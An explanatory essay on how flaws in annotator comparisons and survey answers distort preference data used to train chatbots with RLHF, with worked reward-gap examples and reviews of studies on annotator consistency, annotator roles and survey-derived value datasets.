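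The Global AI Dialogues consulted people in several countries about AI in education, public services and culture. Participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerians took this to mean good-quality answers, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean answers adapted to the individual. A survey that only asked people to rate the importance of accessibility would not have shown this difference.

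An open question like PRISM's could work in a spoken interview, since someone who rarely writes would find it easier to say 40 words than to type them. Comparing replies aloud would be harder. At 150 words a minute, reading out an average Nvidia conversation and both replies would take almost seven minutes, and the listener would have to remember the first reply while hearing the second. Shorter replies would make the task manageable, but people's choices between them might not predict which longer replies they would prefer.

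## What follows for using elicited preferences as training targets?

A faulty survey question misleads the people who read the results. If developers use the answers as a training target, a quantity that an AI system is trained to increase or match, the fault can also change how the system behaves towards everyone who uses it.

The usual way to train a chatbot on annotators' comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from the comparisons to score replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so an error in the comparisons can reach the finished system. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the score at best a proxy for what developers want and warns that a system can become too good at raising it.

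Developers now often reward correctness directly when a computer can verify an answer. According to Lambert, human comparisons mostly shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Those areas often have no correct answer that would reveal a mistake in the data.

### From random answers to a trained system

Suppose reply X is long and detailed, and reply Y is short and plain. Seventy per cent of annotators choose X with probability 0.8, and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.2. Overall, annotators choose X in 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two replies' rewards is the log of the odds, ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

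If the second group finds the task so tiring that 40% of its answers are random, it chooses X 32% of the time instead of 20%. The pooled share rises to 66% and the reward gap to 0.65, although nobody's preference has changed.

| What happens to the answers | Pooled share for X | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No random answers | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% of the second group's answers are random | 66% | 0.65 |
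| The developer removes exactly those random answers | 68% | 0.74 |
| The developer removes them and restores the group's 30% weight | 62% | 0.49 |
| The developer removes the whole second group | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40% of both groups' answers are random | 57% | 0.29 |

When a majority prefers X and a minority prefers Y, random answers spread across both groups make the overall preference for X look weaker, but random answers from the minority alone make it look stronger. Removing the minority's random answers, even with perfect accuracy, makes that error worse unless the developer gives the minority's remaining answers more weight.

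The effect on the finished system depends on how hard the developer trains it to raise the reward. Developers usually include a penalty for moving far from the original model. If training finds the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the odds of writing X instead of Y become

new odds = old odds × *e*<sup>gap/β</sup>

where β is the strength of the penalty. With equal odds at the start and a β of 1, the system writes X 62% of the time if it learns from the accurate data and 66% if it learns from the distorted data. With a β of 0.1, both figures are above 99%. Strong training nearly eliminates the minority's preferred reply even when the measurement is perfect.

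Errors matter most when opinion is closely divided. If the first group were 45% of annotators and the second 55%, X would truly win 47% of comparisons, but the random answers would raise its share to 54%. With a β of 0.1, the system would write X 81% of the time instead of 23%. These figures only illustrate how training can amplify a small error, because real training involves many possible replies and rarely reaches this ideal balance.

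The example also assumes that people who have trouble answering want something different from everyone else. That is plausible for the length of replies, but the field studies don't show that these people would prefer different chatbot replies. They show that some populations have more trouble with particular formats.

### Answers without a preference

People can also give answers when they have no preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should check for this before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements. They place answers on a spectrum by how informative each is about what people value.

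Answers to preference questions range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes come from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many Americans gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Constructed preferences fall in between. People form them on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so they may approve of a treatment with a 90% survival rate but reject the same treatment when told it has a 10% death rate. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues add a fourth category, measurement artefacts, for answers that reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale.

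They propose four tests, each of which asks an annotator for the same judgement in more than one way:

- Repeating a question after a delay can reveal non-attitudes.
- Rewording it can reveal constructed preferences.
- Reversing the order of two replies can show whether people just pick the first.
- Asking several questions about the same value can show whether someone has a coherent position.

None of these tests can detect that two annotators understand a question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both would pass. Developers therefore also need interviews or tests of measurement invariance.

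Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets to see how common inconsistency is. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 136 cases in which a person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. But the replies were identical in only 65 of these cases, and in the others the person may have liked one reply better.

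The researchers classified the 44 cases in which the model was also the same as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled view. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification also depended partly on the subject. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted conflicting scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

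In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests were worded differently but, in the researchers' judgement, meant the same thing. An annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The percentages come from only three pairs and may not apply to other requests, but they show that wording can affect judgements of serious harm.

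### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at what happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in randomly chosen sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in a random set, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

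The half of annotators with lower ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. In simulations, the researchers drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the result for 18.6% of requests.

That figure is probably too high. The paper's appendix reports that labels changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms requests when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half voted, which together make 18.7%. If the headline figure combines them, filtering out the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of labels. Votes among five people also vary by chance, so a fair test would compare this change with the change from removing a random half.

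A bigger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. For example, two annotators might each rate a mild and a serious request about weapons, and a mild and a serious request about privacy. The first gives both weapons requests 90 and both privacy requests 30. Her ratings do not vary within either theme, so her ratio is 0. The second gives both serious requests 90 and both mild ones 30. Her ratio is 1.5, worse than the 1 expected from random answers, although she follows an equally clear rule and pays more attention to the content of each request. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove careful annotators.

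There is still a good case for filtering. Random answers carry no information about what anyone wants, and in the earlier example they effectively gave extra votes to the majority. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 and then at 100 may be clicking without reading. Developers have limited money for annotation, so they have reason to spend it on people whose answers are informative.

Inconsistent annotators may still have preferences, which is a reason not to remove them. In the Indonesian study of generosity, everyone who gave anything made inconsistent choices, yet they clearly favoured people in need. Removing them would have lost that information. That study used a different task, but annotators could be inconsistent for similar reasons, for example if they try to be fair to both chatbots over a series of comparisons.

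Repeated comparisons are a more direct test than the ratio, but people with real preferences can also fail them. Someone who chooses X eight times out of ten will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. If a developer used 20 and required at least 13 matching answers, the test would exclude 87% of people who guess, but also 29% of people who choose X eight times out of ten.

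A developer can give inconsistent annotators less weight instead of removing them. This keeps some of the information in their answers but reduces the influence of any group that finds the task hard. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

A consistency test on long chatbot replies might disproportionately remove people with weaker reading skills, though nobody appears to have tested this. In the personality surveys from poorer countries, such people were more likely to agree with contradictory statements. Education did not predict the ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators, but this is weak evidence that filtering would affect people equally whatever their schooling, because the ratio is a poor measure of inconsistency and these annotators were all able to complete the task.

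### What are the annotators for?

Whether a developer should remove an annotator depends on why it asked for her judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, as members of a group that represents the public.

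OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early system trained with RLHF, used annotators in the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly on whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. That screen was sensible for their purpose but would make no sense for finding out what the public wants, because it removes people for having different opinions. Anthropic's 2022 project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, which Coyne sees as closer to gathering evidence.

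The table applies these roles to the example of replies X and Y. The third column extends Coyne's argument, which is about disagreement between annotators, to people who contradict themselves.

| Role | What the developer wants to know | An annotator who contradicts herself | An annotator with a minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Which reply the designers would choose | Replace her | Replace her if the designers disagree with her |
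| Evidence about a fact | Which reply is correct | Replace her or give her less weight | Find out who is right |
| Evidence about a community | That 62% of choices favour X | Correct for the error but keep her group's weight | Keep her |
| Authority | What a representative group decides | Keep her and improve the question | Keep her |

The last two rows differ because a right to take part, unlike evidence, does not depend on reliability. An election official does not discard a ballot because the voter might choose differently tomorrow. But if a voter cannot read the ballot, counting her mark is not enough to respect her right to vote. On the authority view, a developer that asks people with little schooling to compare long English texts has not really given them a say, even if it counts every answer.

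Coyne thinks annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Few existing panels come close to meeting these conditions, because companies usually require annotators to read fluently and often to have a degree. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to follow the public's judgement while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm its system causes.

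Different roles also require different questions. An annotator giving evidence about others can be asked "Would people in your community find this offensive?", while one deciding what the system may do can be asked "Should the system be allowed to say this?" Annotators who are just told to choose the better reply may interpret the task in different ways, in which case the developer combines answers to different questions. Players in the Ultimatum Game may similarly have had different ideas about who owned the money.

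Because no single role suits every judgement, Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgement separately. Annotators would supply evidence about whether a dosage is correct and what a community finds offensive, while a representative group would decide how the system handles political controversy. Designers could mostly decide matters of style, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. The company would still have to decide how to weigh these judgements against each other.

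Leaving style to the designers is harder to justify for people with low literacy. Whether a reply sounds excited or neutral is a matter of taste, but its length and difficulty can determine whether someone can use it at all.

### Training on survey answers

Some researchers train models on answers to existing surveys instead of on comparisons of replies. The World Values Survey has collected answers about religion, politics, gender and other subjects from people in more than 120 societies. It reaches people who would never work as annotators, but the limits of its questions carry over to models trained on it.

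Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, studied how to protect respondents' privacy in such training. In their ordinary version, without privacy protection, they had a language model reword each of 94 questions 20 times and used a group's median answer as the correct label for all 20 versions. They then trained a model to predict that label.

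The median hides disagreement. Suppose 45% of a group say that journalists cover elections fairly "very often", 10% say "fairly often" and 45% say "not at all often". The median is "fairly often", so a model trained on it would learn a moderate view that only 10% of the group holds.

The median also reflects differences in how people use scales. In the earlier example, two groups held identical opinions, but one gave moderate answers and the other used only the ends of a five-point scale. Their medians would be 4 and 5, so a model trained on them would learn that the second group agrees more strongly. A larger sample would not remove this error.

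Rewording questions makes the dataset look bigger than it is. Qi and colleagues had 1,880 training and test items, based on only 94 human answers per group. They sensibly kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. However, nobody asked respondents the reworded questions, so the method assumes that their answers would have stayed the same. If a translation was wrong, the resulting error would appear 20 times in the data.

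In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) designed a survey specifically for training models on Sri Lankan values. They offered it online in Sinhala, Tamil and English for 30 days and received 205 voluntary responses, against a target of 385. They used direct questions and imaginary situations to ask about 51 values, and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed.

In a pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question named it, but supported it when the question described a situation. The researchers concluded that the term was unfamiliar and relied more on situations in the final survey. Even so, only 11% endorsed democracy, 8% anti-corruption and 32% peace. It is hard to believe that two-thirds of these respondents did not value peace. Muthugala and colleagues attribute the low figures for democracy, political freedom and anti-corruption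 partly to how they matched questions to values, and warn against interpreting them as a measure of social importance.

Their rule for choosing values nevertheless relied on these percentages, so a value with 49% endorsement would drop out of the inventory while one with 51% would become a Sri Lankan societal value. The team did not apply the rule consistently. The list that guided the labelling of training examples still included at least eight values with less than 50% endorsement, among them peace and political freedom. Keeping these values may have corrected some of the survey's mistakes, but it also weakens the claim that the survey determined the labels.

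Respondents supplied none of the training examples. A language model turned news articles into about 150,000 short situations and explained how each supported one of the values. The researchers excluded explanations of how a situation might violate a value, so the examples cover few conflicts between values. They translated the examples into Sinhala with Google Translate and left Tamil for future work, even though Tamil speakers had answered the survey.

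Muthugala and colleagues tested the result with 1,000 questions that asked which of two statements was justifiable. Full training on the new data raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 61% to 86%, and from 49% to 80% in Sinhala. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, since 18% of the original model's answers were unusable and about 75% of the rest were already right. A lighter form of training lowered the Sinhala accuracy of another model, Aya-Expanse, from 66% to 41%.

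Gemma 4, a larger model without this training, scored 95%, so a high score does not require Sri Lankan survey data. The benchmark also used the same set of values as the training data, and Sri Lankan students checked the answers. It therefore measures how closely models' answers match the project's view of Sri Lankan values, but not whether that view matches the population's.

### Possible remedies

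The most direct response to differences between groups is to model each group separately. Coyne describes two versions. In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, a model predicts how each annotator would judge an item, and the developer chooses which people or groups should decide and in what proportions. Ramesh and colleagues instead train the system to prioritize whichever group it currently serves worst.

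Separate models keep one group's random answers from mixing with another group's answers, but they do not correct for them. In the example, the second group's true reward gap is −1.39, but random answers shrink it to −0.75. The average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by group size, should be 0.55, but the distorted data give 0.74. Serving the worst-off group first is also unreliable, because random answers are impossible to predict. A group that gives many of them may look badly served even when the system fits its real preferences perfectly.

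If the developer knows what share of answers is random, it can correct for them. With 40% random answers, half of those, or 20% of the total, favour X by chance. Subtracting that 20% from the observed 32% leaves 12%, and dividing by the 60% of answers that are real gives the true figure, 20%. To estimate how much people guess, a developer could include pairs in which one reply is plainly better, as the Tanzanian choice experiment did. But people may guess less on easy pairs than on long, difficult ones, so the correction could be too small.

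Explanations can reveal problems that no correction for guessing would find, such as the reversed answers in Nepal. Asking some annotators to explain their choices between chatbot replies aloud, in their own language, might reveal similar problems. This is an inference from other tasks, though, and people sometimes invent reasons after choosing. Written explanations, such as those in Nvidia's dataset, are less useful because they exclude people who do not write easily.

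Deliberation, in which people discuss a question before deciding, could help those who have not yet formed a view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it may clarify preferences that are genuine but unsettled. Deliberation also fits Coyne's idea of a representative group with authority. A facilitator could explain the replies aloud, so participants would not need to read them.

However, deliberation makes people's views public, which could cause the embarrassment that the researchers in Bangladesh used a screen to prevent. In a discussion, villagers might defer to the best-educated person present or say what local rules require. Holding a private vote after the discussion would reduce this pressure. Researchers could also compare the result with votes taken beforehand to check whether participants with less schooling moved towards the others more than the reverse.

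Written principles like Anthropic's spare people the long comparisons because a language model judges the replies instead. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI judgements performed about as well as human ones or better on benchmarks. Those results do not show whether the principles reflect what people with little schooling want. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes the principles, but the model still interprets them in each case.

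Preferences about abstract principles can be especially hard to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people readily endorse principles they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The Sri Lankan pilot found a similar problem with the term "political freedom". Researchers would probably do better to present short spoken situations, ask what the system should do, and derive the principles from the answers. They could then read the principles back to participants and test them on new situations.

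A few cheaper changes would help with any of these methods. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting annotators say they are unsure, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar project. Developers could also report exclusions by schooling and reading language, as survey researchers can, and compare the reward model's scores with and without the people they removed. The comparison would show how far the training target depends on who finds the task easy, though not which version of the target is right.
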